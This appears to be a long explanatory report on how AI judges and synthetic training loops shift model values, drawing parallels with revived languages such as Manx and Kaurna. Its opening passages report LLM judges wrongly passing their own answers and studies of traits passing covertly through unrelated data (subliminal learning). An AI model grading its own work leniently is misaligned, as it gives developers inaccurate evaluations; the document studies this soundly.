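Many studies report that models acting as judges rate their own answers too highly. Pombal and colleagues tested whether precise criteria would prevent this. They had 12 models grade answers against requirements that a program could verify, such as "no commas". For requirements that an answer had failed, they compared how often each model wrongly passed its own answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

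Some models were more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass their own answers than other models' answers. In a programming test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to do so, but it graded 97% of that test correctly, so the ratio is based on rare mistakes. On HealthBench, where many criteria are matters of judgment, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points and affected criteria about communication more than those about accuracy. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, however, was harsher on its own medical answers than on those of others. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

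A model that rates its own answers highly isn't necessarily biased, since its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares each judge's scores with separate gold judgments of quality. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model may also choose its own wrong answer by mistake rather than out of bias, because it tends to get hard questions wrong and also judges answers to them poorly.

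To separate self-preference from uncertainty, researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model and counted only the extra votes the judge gave its own answer. Uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Some large effects remained. Google's Gemma 2 9B still favored its own inferior answers by 23 percentage points on a test of general helpfulness.

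During training, the model being trained usually writes both answers in a pair, so a labeling model can't pick its own answer. It could still favor whichever answer reads more like its own writing. If it habitually recommends counseling, for example, it could favor answer B.

### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model fitted entirely to human choices can have this problem too, because it starts as a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

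Earlier work had found that one developer's Llama-based reward model gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom", while the same developer's Gemma-based model, trained on the same preference data, scored "Love" highest. Christian and colleagues found that across 27 versions of the question about the greatest thing, Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships. The pattern reversed across 27 versions that asked about the worst thing, which fits the same difference in values. The underlying language models showed the same difference before they became reward models.

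The researchers then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human and synthetic preference comparisons, the gap between them narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. With roughly 100,000, the two came close together, but models built on Alibaba's Qwen remained distinct. In another developer's pair of Llama and Gemma reward models, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because the training method deliberately preserved parts of the base model.

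One-word answers are very different from advice about a family, and the controlled training runs used models of only 2 to 3 billion parameters. But the choice between the letter to the father and the counselor is a choice between independence and keeping a relationship, which is where these models differ. Because the record has few comparisons about estrangement, the choice of base model might change the verdict, though nobody has tested this directly.

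### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer can look for a preference for counseling by reading the answers a labeling model picks. Subliminal learning is harder to spot, because a trait passes from one model to another through data that has no visible connection to the trait. In the original 2025 experiments, researchers told a model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second model on the rest. The second model named cats as its favorite animal more often after this training.

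Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) show in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* how fragile subliminal learning can be. LoRA saves compute by freezing a model and training a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called rank. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. It also depended on context. After training on numbers from a model that favored wolves, a model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favorite animals, up from 9%, if it saw the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them.

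Those students learned from text the biased model had written. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* that a biased judge can also pass on a trait just by choosing between number sequences that a neutral student wrote.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) came closest to the way developers use AI feedback. Its student models wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables and learned only from the scores of a judge that preferred one animal. The researchers tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, and showed that the preference transferred in 17. The effects were small, typically changing the odds between two animals' names by about 7%, and in several combinations the student's actual choices hardly changed. The students had only 1 to 2 billion parameters. Judges that favored rude or harsh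 answers could also pass on those traits.

Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the student. A developer can therefore lower the risk by choosing an unrelated labeling model, which should also make self-preference less likely. But that model has its own base model, and may lean differently on whether to send the letter.

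## How repeated training on synthetic judgments shifts values

A labeling model with a slight preference does little damage in one round of training. The damage grows over repeated rounds because each new model learns from answers that the last model wrote and the labeling model selected. Suppose the record splits 60 to 40 between the letter to the father and the suggestion of a counselor, and a model starts with the same split. If the labeling model picks the letter over the counselor 55 times out of 100, the trained model will write the letter 92% of the time after ten rounds.

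### One round of the loop

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyzed this loop mathematically with image generators in mind. Midjourney, for example, generates four images for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects these picks, and later models may train on them. This process doesn't require a reward model or reinforcement learning.

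In each round the model writes K answers to a request, a judge picks one, and the next model trains to imitate the picks. The judge can be a person or a labeling model. Its choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, extended from two answers to K:

P(judge picks x) = e^r(x) / (sum of e^r over the K answers)

If K is large, each possible answer turns up among the candidates about as often as the model writes it. Call that frequency p(x). If the next model imitates the picks perfectly, its frequencies are

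new p(x) = p(x) × e^r(x) / Z

where Z is the average of e^r over the current model's answers. Dividing by Z makes the new frequencies add up to 1.

A judge that picks the letter over the counselor suggestion 55% of the time scores the letter 0.2 higher, so each letter counts e^0.2, or about 1.22, times as much as each counselor suggestion. If 600 of 1,000 candidates are letters and 400 suggest a counselor, the picks split 733 to 400, and the next model writes the letter 64.7% of the time. The ratio of letters to counselor suggestions grows by the same factor every round. After ten rounds it is 1.5 × e², or about 11 to 1, so the model writes the letter 92% of the time.

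Neither the record nor the judge ever favored the letter by more than 60 to 40. A judge that reproduced the record's split exactly, favoring the letter 60 times out of 100, would be worse, because the score gap would be 0.41 and the model would reach 99% in ten rounds. The judge's leaning sets the direction and speed of the model's shift, but even an accurate judge pushes a divided question toward unanimity if developers apply it repeatedly.

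Using fewer candidates per request slows this shift. With only two, both are often letters or both are counselor suggestions, so the judge can't favor one kind over the other. The model then reaches 81% after ten rounds and 92% after twenty.

Ferbach and colleagues also show that, for large K, t rounds of selection give the same result as one run of RLHF with β set to 1/t. Ten rounds therefore have the same effect as lowering β from 1 to 0.1, the change that made the seven-to-three split in the first section almost unanimous. A high β also limits drift less than it seems to if developers measure distance from the latest model each round instead of from the original, because the small changes add up.

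### Why the average rises and variety vanishes

Write w for e^r, the weight that selection gives an answer. Since each answer's frequency grows in proportion to its weight, the new average of w is the old average of w² divided by the old average of w. That works out as

new average of w = old average of w + (variance of w) / (old average of w)

A variance can't be negative, so the average never falls, and it rises fastest when the answers differ most in score. But the average can't exceed the weight of the best answer, so the gains must shrink toward zero, and the variance must shrink with them. In the example, the letter gains 4.7 percentage points in the first round and 1.4 in the eleventh, because few counselor suggestions remain to replace.

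Ferbach and colleagues prove a version of this for any K of two or more. If the scores stay fixed and have an upper limit, and the model can represent any distribution and trains on unlimited data, it ends up writing only answers with the highest score. Answers tied for the highest score keep their relative frequencies, so ten wordings of the letter could all remain if the judge scored them equally. The loop removes only the variety that affects the score, which on a question of value is the variety a developer would want to keep.

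The loop still converges when judges disagree. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) let scores vary between people and between occasions, and the loop converges on whatever has the highest weight on average. They also prove that the outcome is unstable, meaning that a tiny change in the scores can reverse it. If the judge scored the letter 0.01 lower than the counselor suggestion instead of 0.2 higher, the loop would eventually converge on the counselor suggestion, despite its starting share of 40%, but it would take much longer.

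### Mixing the record back in

Suppose a fraction s of each round's training data comes from the record. This is the record share, and in these papers "real data" or "reference data" plays the same part. If q(x) is the frequency of an answer in the record, the update becomes

new p(x) = s × q(x) + (1 − s) × p(x) × e^r(x) / Z

Now the judge pulls the model toward the letter and the record pulls it back. The table shows the percentage of letters, starting from 60%, with the same gap of 0.2.

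| Rounds | No record | Record share of one fifth | Record share of one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 64% | 62% |
| 5 | 80% | 71% | 64% |
| 10 | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| 20 | 99% | 74% | 64% |

Simple arithmetic confirms the resting points. With a record share of one fifth, the model settles at 74.5% letters, and selection raises that to 78.1%. Four fifths of 78.1 is 62.5, and adding one fifth of the record's 60, which is 12, gives 74.5 again. With a share of one half, the model settles at 64.4%, selection raises that to 68.9%, and the average of 68.9 and 60 is 64.4. A general formula for the resting point in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figures.

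Mixing in the record stops the drift but doesn't undo it. As long as the judge scores the two answers differently, the model settles away from 60%. But every answer keeps at least s times its frequency in the record. At a share of one fifth, counselor suggestions can't fall below 8%, however low the judge scores them, so the letter can't rise above 92%. With a score gap of 2 instead of 0.2, the letter would settle at 91%. With that same gap and a share of one half, it would settle at 78%.

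### What the theorems guarantee

Ferbach and colleagues first consider a loop without a judge, where a model trains on a mixture of real data and its own unselected output. Earlier work proved that the model stays near the best available model if less than a third of the data is synthetic. Ferbach and colleagues extend this result to larger synthetic fractions, if the best available model is close to the real data and training starts near that model. The closer the best available model is to the real data, the larger the synthetic fraction can be.

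When a judge selects the synthetic answers, a model that starts out matching the reference data moves away from it with retraining, as the example showed. Its average weight always stays above the starting value, by at least an amount that grows with the initial variance. The model stays within a fixed distance of the reference data if the record share is above 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of answers the judge compares. This threshold is one half for two answers, three quarters for four, and seven eighths for eight.

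This limit can be loose. With two candidates and a record share of two thirds, it allows any answer to become twice as frequent as in the record, so a letter that starts at 60% could reach 100% without exceeding it. With a share of nine tenths, no answer can grow by more than an eighth, so the letter can't pass 67.5%. Zhao and colleagues prove that above the same threshold the loop settles at the same point wherever it starts, and that small changes in the scores then have only small effects. A share below the threshold may still be safe. The example settles at 74% with a share of one fifth, even though it assumes a very large K, for which the threshold approaches 100%.

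Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes such as planes, cats and frogs. In each round a model generated 50,000 images and a simulated judge kept 2,500 of them. When the judge rewarded images that a classifier recognized as planes, within ten rounds the model was producing almost only planes.

A second judge rewarded images that the classifier could identify with confidence, whatever the class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so those classes crowded out the rest. A labeling model that rewards only clear writing could shift values in the same way. A firm letter is easier to write clearly than a suggestion to wait and talk to someone, so rewarding clarity might gradually favor estrangement.

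When two thirds of the data in the second test came from real images, the classes stayed about equally common, while the average reward rose a little and then leveled off. This is the strongest argument for mixing in real data, because the model kept some of the improvement without losing variety. But the test used pictures of things like planes and frogs, so it doesn't show what share of real data would be needed for questions of value.

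### When the judge changes too

So far the judge's scores have stayed fixed, but if the judges are people who use the model, their views may move toward what they read. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which people who wrote with a biased AI assistant shifted their own opinions on the topic. In their model of the loop, people's preferences move a little toward the AI's average output after every round. Judges who began with no opinion about the father would come to favor the letter because the AI writes it more often, and picking it would make it more common still.

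Without reference data, any answer with a large enough initial lead comes to dominate. Wei and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who at first preferred planes in one run and cats in another. Planes grew from about 10% of the images to more than 95% in 20 rounds in the first run, and cats came to dominate in the second. When real images made up 90% of each round's data, both runs stayed close to an even split among the classes. At 50%, four classes that the users hadn't favored fell from 10% each to between 6% and 8%.

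The paper's theorem guarantees a single outcome if the synthetic fraction is small enough, but the condition is too strict to be practical. At the strength of preference in these experiments, it would allow about one synthetic example in ten billion. The runs with 10% synthetic data were stable anyway, and the paper describes the constants as worst-case. The practical lesson for developers is that if users' values have shifted along with the model's, new feedback from them will show little disagreement, and only judgments from before the shift can reveal the drift.

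In ordinary RLHF, developers often retrain the reward model between rounds on comparisons of the language model's latest answers, so that it keeps up with the language model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the language model also influences the reward model, by supplying the answers it learns from. Standard training ignores this influence. The language model moves toward answers that the reward model overrates, those answers fill the next round's comparisons, and retraining can reinforce the mistake. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse.

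In a simulation where the researchers knew the correct result, standard training approached it at first and then moved away. This was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. The researchers' remedy adjusts each answer's score according to how it would change the reward model. Since nobody can observe the true error, a practical version uses the change in scores from the reward model's last retraining. If an answer's score fell after retraining on new comparisons, the old score was probably too high, and training should discount the scores of similar answers.

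Gauthier and colleagues tried this on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters over 500 steps. On 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the practical version beat standard training 242 to 201, with 374 ties. A version with access to the true preferences won 440 to 256. Models, not people, supplied the preferences and judged the final answers, and none of the questions were about values. The simulation result matters most here because training still went wrong even though the reward model received accurate feedback on current answers throughout, which shows that fresh feedback helps only if the reward model can learn from it.

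### When models train on each other's outputs

Few models learn only from their own answers. A developer may use one company's model to write examples and another's to judge them, and text from both models ends up on the web, where it becomes training data for later models. When a model is repeatedly trained only on its own outputs, more human selection always brings it closer to what the selectors reward. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) show in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* that this can stop being true as soon as two models share data.

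Each of the two models trains on a mixture of real data, unselected synthetic data and synthetic data that people have selected. Some of the synthetic data comes from the other model. Alignment here means the average reward on a set of test requests. If both models get enough real data, they reach a stable state. The question is whether adding selected data for one model raises or lowers its alignment in that state.

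It can fall if the two models serve people with opposite preferences, because some of the selected data that the first model takes in will push that model the wrong way. Less obviously, it can also fall even if the selected data pushes the model in the right direction.

Suppose a developer wants letters that respect the user's decision, and human selection adds 1 point of respect but takes away 1 point of warmth. A second model learns from the first one's letters, and the first then learns from the second's. For every point of warmth the letters have lost, this exchange costs another half point of warmth and 0.8 points of respect, perhaps because the second model turns cold letters into dismissive ones. The selection continues in every round:

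| Round | Respect | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | +0.2 | −1.5 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −1.75 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −1.875 |
| Eventually | −0.6 | −2.0 |

Selection works in the first round, so a developer who checked only then would want more of it. But by the third round, the letters are less respectful than they were without any selection.

The general result of Zhang and colleagues has the same form. They multiply the direction in which the selected data pushes the model by a matrix that accounts for all the influence that returns through the other model. The final effect of more selection is how far the resulting direction points toward better alignment. More selection is certain to help if the initial push points closely enough toward better alignment and the models influence each other weakly enough.

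The paper's worked example uses a text model and an image model, and selection that should help ends up lowering alignment. The arithmetic is right, but repeated training would never reach the resting point the example describes, because with the numbers given, one combination of traits grows about 1.64-fold each time it passes through both models. The example of respect and warmth avoids this problem because each successive effect is half the size of the last. The reversal still occurs there, so the paper's argument holds despite the flaw in its worked example.

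Its experiments are stronger evidence. In a simulation with 24 traits, more selection for one model lowered the other's alignment when the two were strongly linked, but not when the link was weak. Another experiment trained two image generators on CIFAR-10, one with a judge that rewarded warm colors and the other with a judge that rewarded cool colors. Half of each model's data was real and half was selected. Adding 2,000 selected images per round for the warm-color model raised its reward when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but lowered its reward when that share was higher.

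Zhang and colleagues call these experiments stress tests, and some of the images came out almost a single color. The experiments show that more human selection doesn't always help, but not how often it makes results worse in practice. The theory also assumes a training problem simpler than that of a real neural network.

Their only test with language models had a different purpose. One small Qwen model learned to summarize long articles and another to paraphrase short texts, and each trained entirely on data from the other. The models' scores on their own tasks hardly changed, but each improved on the other's kind of text, which their usual tests didn't pick up. A developer who tests a model only on everyday requests could likewise miss a change in how it answers people who want to leave their families.

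### Model collapse and accumulating data

Variety can also disappear without any judge. If 1% of a model's answers suggest that the user ask a sister to speak to the father first, and the next model trains on 100 of those answers, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the suggestion. The next model may then never make it, and neither will any later model that learns only from its predecessor. Larger samples postpone the loss, but sufficiently rare suggestions can still be missed. Researchers call this kind of degradation model collapse, after a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Shumailov and others, which found that the rare parts of the original data disappear first.

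Collapse and selection by a judge need different remedies. A larger sample reduces the chance losses behind collapse, just as it reduces labeling noise. But it can't weaken selection, which occurs in the calculations above even with unlimited data.

Much of the debate about collapse concerns what happens to old data. In the early experiments, each model's output replaced the data before it. Gerstgrasser and others argued in 2024 that this is unrealistic, because people don't delete the old web when new pages appear. They found that a model can avoid collapse if synthetic data accumulates alongside the original human data. Ferbach and colleagues add, however, that if no judge selects among outputs and each earlier round keeps a fixed weight in the mixture, the model stops changing but doesn't move back toward the human data.

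Accumulation gives less protection against a judge's bias. Suppose the record stays in the pool, every round adds an equal amount of selected answers, and the judge still scores the letter 0.2 higher. After ten rounds, the model writes the letter 69% of the time, compared with 92% when each round's data replaces the last. But the record's share of the pool shrinks every round, so the rate keeps rising. It reaches 77% after a hundred rounds, whereas keeping the record at a constant one fifth of the data would have held it at 74%. The record therefore has to stay in the pool and also keep up its share of each round's data.

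Language-model experiments also suggest that adding human data doesn't fully solve the problem. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2023) tested a training loop on logical expressions. The answers stayed correct but grew less diverse, and fresh data slowed this decline without stopping it. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) trained 20 generations of models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on a pool that accumulated both synthetic posts and new human ones. The generated tweets barely changed when one sixteenth of each addition was synthetic. Their quality and diversity fell further as that fraction rose to about one half, beyond which more synthetic data made little difference.

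The source of the human data mattered too. Kovač and colleagues trained models on Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia text together and looked for features of the human data that predicted how much the output degraded. Of the 21 features with a clear effect, only three affected text from a different site. If the same is true of topics, a large amount of human data about cooking and travel would do little to protect a model's answers about estrangement.

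Most of this research did not test values directly. The CIFAR-10 experiments measured classes and colors, and the work on collapse mainly measured quality and diversity. The closest test of a value was another experiment by Kovač and colleagues, who tracked the political leaning of tweets in the style of US senators. They started from five mixtures of left-wing and right-wing tweets. A larger language model rated the leaning of the output, but no judge selected any of the output.

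Strongly partisan mixtures became more moderate as neutral tweets gradually replaced extreme ones. A moderately left-wing mixture moved further left, while a moderately right-wing one crossed to the left. Every generation began from a fresh base model, so the base models' own leanings may have re-entered each time, much as differences between Llama and Gemma appeared in the reward models that Christian and colleagues studied. The experiment didn't separate this explanation from others. It covers only small models and one country's politics, but it shows that a political leaning can shrink, grow or reverse in a training loop even when nobody chooses which answers to keep.

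## How revived languages changed without native speakers

Researchers usually stop a training loop after ten or twenty rounds, whereas the Manx revival, which nobody designed as an experiment, has gone on for decades. Adults have learned the language from books, recordings and one another, and linguists can compare the Manx they speak with surviving records of native speakers.

Lewin made that comparison after about twenty years in the Manx-speaking community. The examples of Revived Manx come from writing since the mid-twentieth century and from recorded interviews published for learners. All the speakers learned Manx as teenagers or adults, and others in the community would regard them as fluent. The examples of Traditional Manx come from the Bible, eighteenth-century sermons, and the stories and speech of later native speakers. Where the two differ, Lewin looks for a cause in English,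 in revivalists' ideas about good Manx, in patterns within the language, or in mistakes in reference works.

The study doesn't measure how common each change is. Lewin judges from experience that all the new forms are fairly common, or at least illustrate wider trends, but it's unclear whether a tenth of speakers or most of them use a given form. Lewin was also looking mainly for differences, so the results don't show how much of the language stayed the same. The proposed causes are inferences, some much firmer than others.

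### Habits carried over from English

Many English speakers don't pronounce the r in "bird", and they add an r between vowels in phrases like "law and order". Speakers of Revived Manx very often do both, although neither is usual in the Gaelic languages (Manx, Irish and Scottish Gaelic). Three combinations of a vowel and r that were distinct in traditional Manx can now all sound like the vowel in English "bird".

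This change began before the revival. The last native speakers also dropped some of their r's, as a scholar had reported by 1894, though this didn't necessarily alter the vowel before the r. A learner who imitated those speakers perfectly would have picked up a language that was already changing.

English influence on pronouns is harder to hear. Traditional Manx has a plain word for "he", *eh*, and an emphatic one, *eshyn*, which implies a contrast with somebody else. English speakers make that contrast by saying "he" louder, and some speakers of Revived Manx do the same with *eh*. Lewin found an example in a video lesson from a course that had perhaps not yet taught the emphatic forms. Students who copy the video may never lose the habit.

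Other speakers use the emphatic forms too often. In one story, a character has to look after a baby, and the writer uses the emphatic word for "she". A reader of Traditional Manx would expect a contrast with someone else who might have looked after the baby, but the story mentions nobody else. Lewin suggests that some speakers have reinterpreted these pronouns as similar to French *moi* or the "me" in "It's me". Every word in such a sentence is genuine Manx, so checking only the vocabulary would miss the change.

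### Changes meant to improve the language

Some revivalists wanted to remove English from Manx, including English that native speakers had used for generations. In Traditional Manx, even in the Bible, the usual word for "back", as in "come back", was the English loanword *back*. Many speakers now say *er-ash*, which looks Gaelic and resembles the Irish phrase for "back". But *er-ash* already meant "flourishing", or "coming to light after being lost". Many of these speakers don't know the older meaning, so the attempt to make the language more Manx lost a distinction that native speakers had made.

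Contact with native speakers did not prevent this kind of change, because some revivalists thought the native speakers were wrong. Douglas Fargher, who compiled an influential English–Manx dictionary in 1979, wrote in its preface that it had always appalled him to hear the last native speakers use anglicized forms of Gaelic names. In 2000 Phil Gawne, then a Manx language officer, listed "a general improvement on the grammar which was used by the native speakers" among the advantages of having no native-speaking community.

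Revivalists also invented phrases that sounded Gaelic but had no model in any Gaelic language. Speakers of Traditional Manx generally expressed "I hope" with an ordinary verb, *treishteil*. Many people now say *s'treisht lhiam*, literally "is hope with me". Manx has other expressions with this structure, which probably appeal to people because they look very unlike English. But no Gaelic language commonly uses the structure to express hope. The usual Irish phrase is literally "I have an eye", and the Scottish Gaelic one is "I am in hope".

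The phrase isn't in Fargher's 1979 dictionary, so it probably spread later. Lewin found an early version, without "with me", in a 1966 preface by Robert Thomson, a Celtic scholar and leading advocate of staying close to the traditional language. Even someone who knew the old texts well and wanted to follow them could write a phrase that isn't in them.

Thomson's writing also goes back too far in one respect. The Manx for "listening", *geaishtagh*, begins with a g left over from an old word for "at". By the eighteenth century, native speakers usually kept that g in other constructions too, where "at" had never belonged. Some modern writers, including Thomson, leave it out there. That is historically more logical, but Lewin argues that eighteenth-century native speakers would probably have considered it a mistake. The restored grammar is older than the texts the revival relies on.

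### Combining two correct patterns

Some changes come from combining existing Manx constructions, rather than from English or a wish to avoid it. Manx speakers can express "only" with a negative and the word for "but", roughly as in "I haven't but one". They can also move part of a sentence to the front for emphasis, as in "It's John who came". Some speakers of Revived Manx combine the two, roughly as in "It isn't but John who came", meaning that only John came.

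Lewin found no example of the two patterns combined in the digitized texts of Traditional Manx, though both are authentic and a learner could reasonably expect them to work together. One possible reason is that the first pattern tends to put the emphasized words late in the sentence, while the second puts them early. The combination occasionally appears in Irish and Scottish Gaelic, but native speakers of Irish reject at least some versions of it.

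The absence of a form is stronger evidence when the form would be expected to appear often. If native speakers had used the combination once in every 300,000 words on average, a search of 600,000 words would be expected to find two examples, but it would find none about 14% of the time (e⁻²). If they had used it once in every 100,000 words, the chance of finding none would be only about 0.2%. Lewin says that the native speakers either couldn't use the form or avoided it. The texts alone can't settle which, but anyone could have found out quickly by asking Maddrell.

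### An error that the reference works repeated

The strongest evidence of a cause concerns the preposition *quail*, which means "towards" or "to meet". It comes from a phrase meaning "in the meeting of", so it takes a possessive when the person met is a pronoun. *Ny quail*, "to meet her", is literally roughly "in her meeting". Native speakers left the possessive out when a noun followed, just as English uses "her" in "for her sake" but not in "for the woman's sake".

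Several reference works state or imply that the possessive is always necessary. Fargher's dictionary has *ny quail ben* for "to meet a woman", which is like saying "for her the woman's sake" in English. The misconception lasted from the 1930s to the 2000s. Speakers today use at least four versions, including the traditional one, two that add a word for "to" or "with", and one with the extra possessive.

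No other preposition in Manx behaves like this. Learners who trusted the dictionary got the form wrong, though analogy with other prepositions would have given them the right one. Lewin takes the error's survival as a sign that reference works have enough authority in a small community for a single book to change how people speak.

A pronunciation may have spread in the same way. The spelling *ay* stands for several vowels in Manx, including long e and long a. Native speakers said *maynrey*, "happy", with a long e, but many people now use a long a, which Lewin traces to a pronouncing dictionary of 1938. People who had never heard a native speaker say the word couldn't tell the vowel from the spelling, so they probably followed the dictionary.

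### What survived, and how people noticed the rest

Traditional Manx speakers often added a short consonant before the final sound of a stressed syllable, and many speakers of Revived Manx do the same. No other Gaelic language has this feature, and standard Manx spelling has never shown it, so it probably came down by ear from the revivalists who spent time with the last native speakers.

The extra consonant survived, but it changed. It can be more distinct than it used to be, it is especially common in certain words, and one speaker in Lewin's corpus said the same word both with and without it. Speakers also mix regional pronunciations. Many say *kione* ("head") in the northern way, although its spelling suits the southern one, and combine it with southern forms, which no single traditional speaker would have done.

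Lewin thinks features like the extra consonant survived because people recognized them as distinctively Manx. The contrast between *eh* and *eshyn* matters more in conversation but is much less noticeable. If that explanation is right, learners kept what they noticed, largely regardless of how much it mattered to the meaning. A developer who judges a model by a few well-known traits could make the same mistake.

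The differences between old and new Manx became easier to see when the traditional texts went online, followed by recordings of native speakers on YouTube. Anyone can now look up a word in minutes, whereas a teacher who wondered about *er-ash* would once have had to search a printed Bible for examples. In *Constructing "Traditional Manx"*, a later study based on interviews and teaching materials, Lewin describes speakers who want to follow native usage more closely and to accept more English loanwords, partly because Revived Manx varies so much that learners want a clearer model.

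Better access let people argue about particular sentences instead of general impressions of how the old speakers had talked. It didn't settle which changes to reverse, and many speakers still prefer the purist forms.

### Breton changed while native speakers were alive

Breton, the Celtic language of Brittany in France, still has native speakers, but most people who learn it as a second language speak what linguists call Neo-Breton. They reject French loanwords, even ones long established in the traditional dialects, and borrow from other Celtic languages instead. They also smooth out differences between dialects. Lewin notes that French still has a pervasive influence on their pronunciation and sentence structure, and that they may be largely unaware of it.

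The two tendencies can coexist because loanwords are easy to spot and French word order isn't. Someone can remove every French word from a sentence and leave its French structure intact. Manx speakers did much the same, replacing the English word *back* but keeping English vowels.

Mainstream Breton learners drifted from native speech even though they had native speakers to ask, and a minority make a point of learning a local dialect from them. This weakens the simplest explanation for the changes in Manx, that learners drifted because they had nobody to ask. Native speakers can correct drift, but only if learners treat native speech as the standard. Similarly, a company might employ thousands of labelers and still train mostly on a model's judgments.

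The speakers who judge correct usage can change too. On Guernsey, in the Channel Islands, a couple of hundred people still speak the local Norman language, Giernesiei, fluently, and most of them are over 80. Sallabank, in *Purism, variation, change and 'authenticity'*, reports that many islanders who consider themselves native speakers have gaps in their knowledge, often because they have hardly anyone to talk to. They fill some of these gaps with French. Traditionalists object to influence from English but often don't notice influence from French, which has had prestige on the island for centuries. Their status as native speakers also makes it hard for them to admit when they're unsure.

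### Mistakes by learners and mistakes in what they learn from

Some linguists accept that a revived language will be a hybrid. Ghil'ad Zuckermann and Michael Walsh have warned Australian revivalists against purism and pointed to English features in the Kaurna spoken today. Amery replies that they confuse the Kaurna that learners speak with the Kaurna that teachers and textbooks give them to learn from.

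Kaurna has three r-like sounds, and learners often replace the rolled one, as in *warra*, "language", with an English r. Amery doesn't want teachers to correct this constantly, since people learn by speaking and may give up if someone keeps interrupting. A teacher can repeat the word correctly instead. But nobody should use a learner's attempt as the recording that accompanies a course. The Kaurna group that produces teaching materials tries to keep the three sounds distinct.

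Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the distinction. Suppose 5% of the learners in each class pick up a particular error on their own. If every class learns from sound materials, the share stays at 5%. Now suppose each class learns only from the one before. Anyone whose model has the error copies it, and 5% of the others pick it up as before. After ten classes, the share with the error is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

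or 40%. If the error is in the textbook, nearly everyone has it after one class.

Amery has made such errors too. For a lullaby published in 1990, he translated "your mother" word for word as *ninko ngangkitta*, not knowing that Kaurna has a single word for it, *ninkaii*. When the song appeared again in 1999, a footnote gave the better form. But the tape still had the old one, so anyone who learned the song by ear would have learned the mistake.

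Other people's errors were harder to trace. Two South Australian organizations that campaign for Aboriginal rights and recognition produced posters with nine supposedly Kaurna terms. Amery could match only one, *tampillampilla*, to the known rules for forming words. The posters translated it as "recognition", but by analogy with *kamballamballa*, "cook", it should mean a person who recognizes. When Amery tried to find out who had made up the words, the contact person didn't know and others refused to discuss it.

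A badly translated instruction manual does no harm to English because readers have plenty of good English to compare it with, but so little is printed in Kaurna that a poster can be a noticeable part of what people read. Amery therefore wants public texts corrected as carefully as textbooks, and asks anyone who introduces a word to explain how they formed it.

His distinction is sound, but it's difficult to maintain in a language with no native speakers. Every Kaurna teacher is also a learner, and children of Kaurna-speaking parents will hear their parents' mistakes long before they can read. The Manx video lesson shows how easily beginners copy a simplification made for them. For a model, the distinction may not exist at all, because an answer it writes for a user can become training data for its successor unless someone keeps it out.

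### Pages that no fluent speaker wrote

Greenlandic is a living official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, not a revived one. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), by a member of Wikimedia's Language Committee, explains why the committee agreed to close the Greenlandic edition that September. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and machine translation had frequently filled them with nonsense. The only active administrator, who had academic expertise in the language, had to keep finding and deleting this text.

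*MIT Technology Review* brought the problem to wider attention in 2025. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, the magazine found that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had used translation software to write much of Greenlandic Wikipedia. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found many pages that looked like Greenlandic to outsiders but were often wrong or unreadable. The contributors had no way of telling whether the pages made sense.

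Wikipedia can be one of the largest collections of online text in a small language, so developers may use it to train the next translation systems. Those systems would then produce worse Greenlandic, which other volunteers could post. Having little text makes the problem worse, as it does for Kaurna. A thousand faulty pages make up about 0.1% of the data when a developer also has a million good pages, but half of it when there are only a thousand good ones.

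Eurac Research calls this a "doom loop". The first half, bad translations on the site, is well documented. The second half is plausible, but neither Eurac Research nor the committee reports measuring it. To show it, someone would have to train two translation systems, one with the faulty pages and one without, and ask Greenlandic speakers to compare the results.

Speakers of Inuktitut, a related language in northern Canada, have noticed poor output from current models. Baker's *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* (2026) quotes Ali Mehdi, whose company builds Inuktitut tools, as saying that ChatGPT answers questions in gibberish. Mehdi blames developers who took the data without consulting Inuit communities. That can't be the whole explanation, since text taken without permission may still be good, but developers who consulted speakers could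 have learned which text was bad. Mehdi's company had community members help build its own translation tool to make sure it was accurate.

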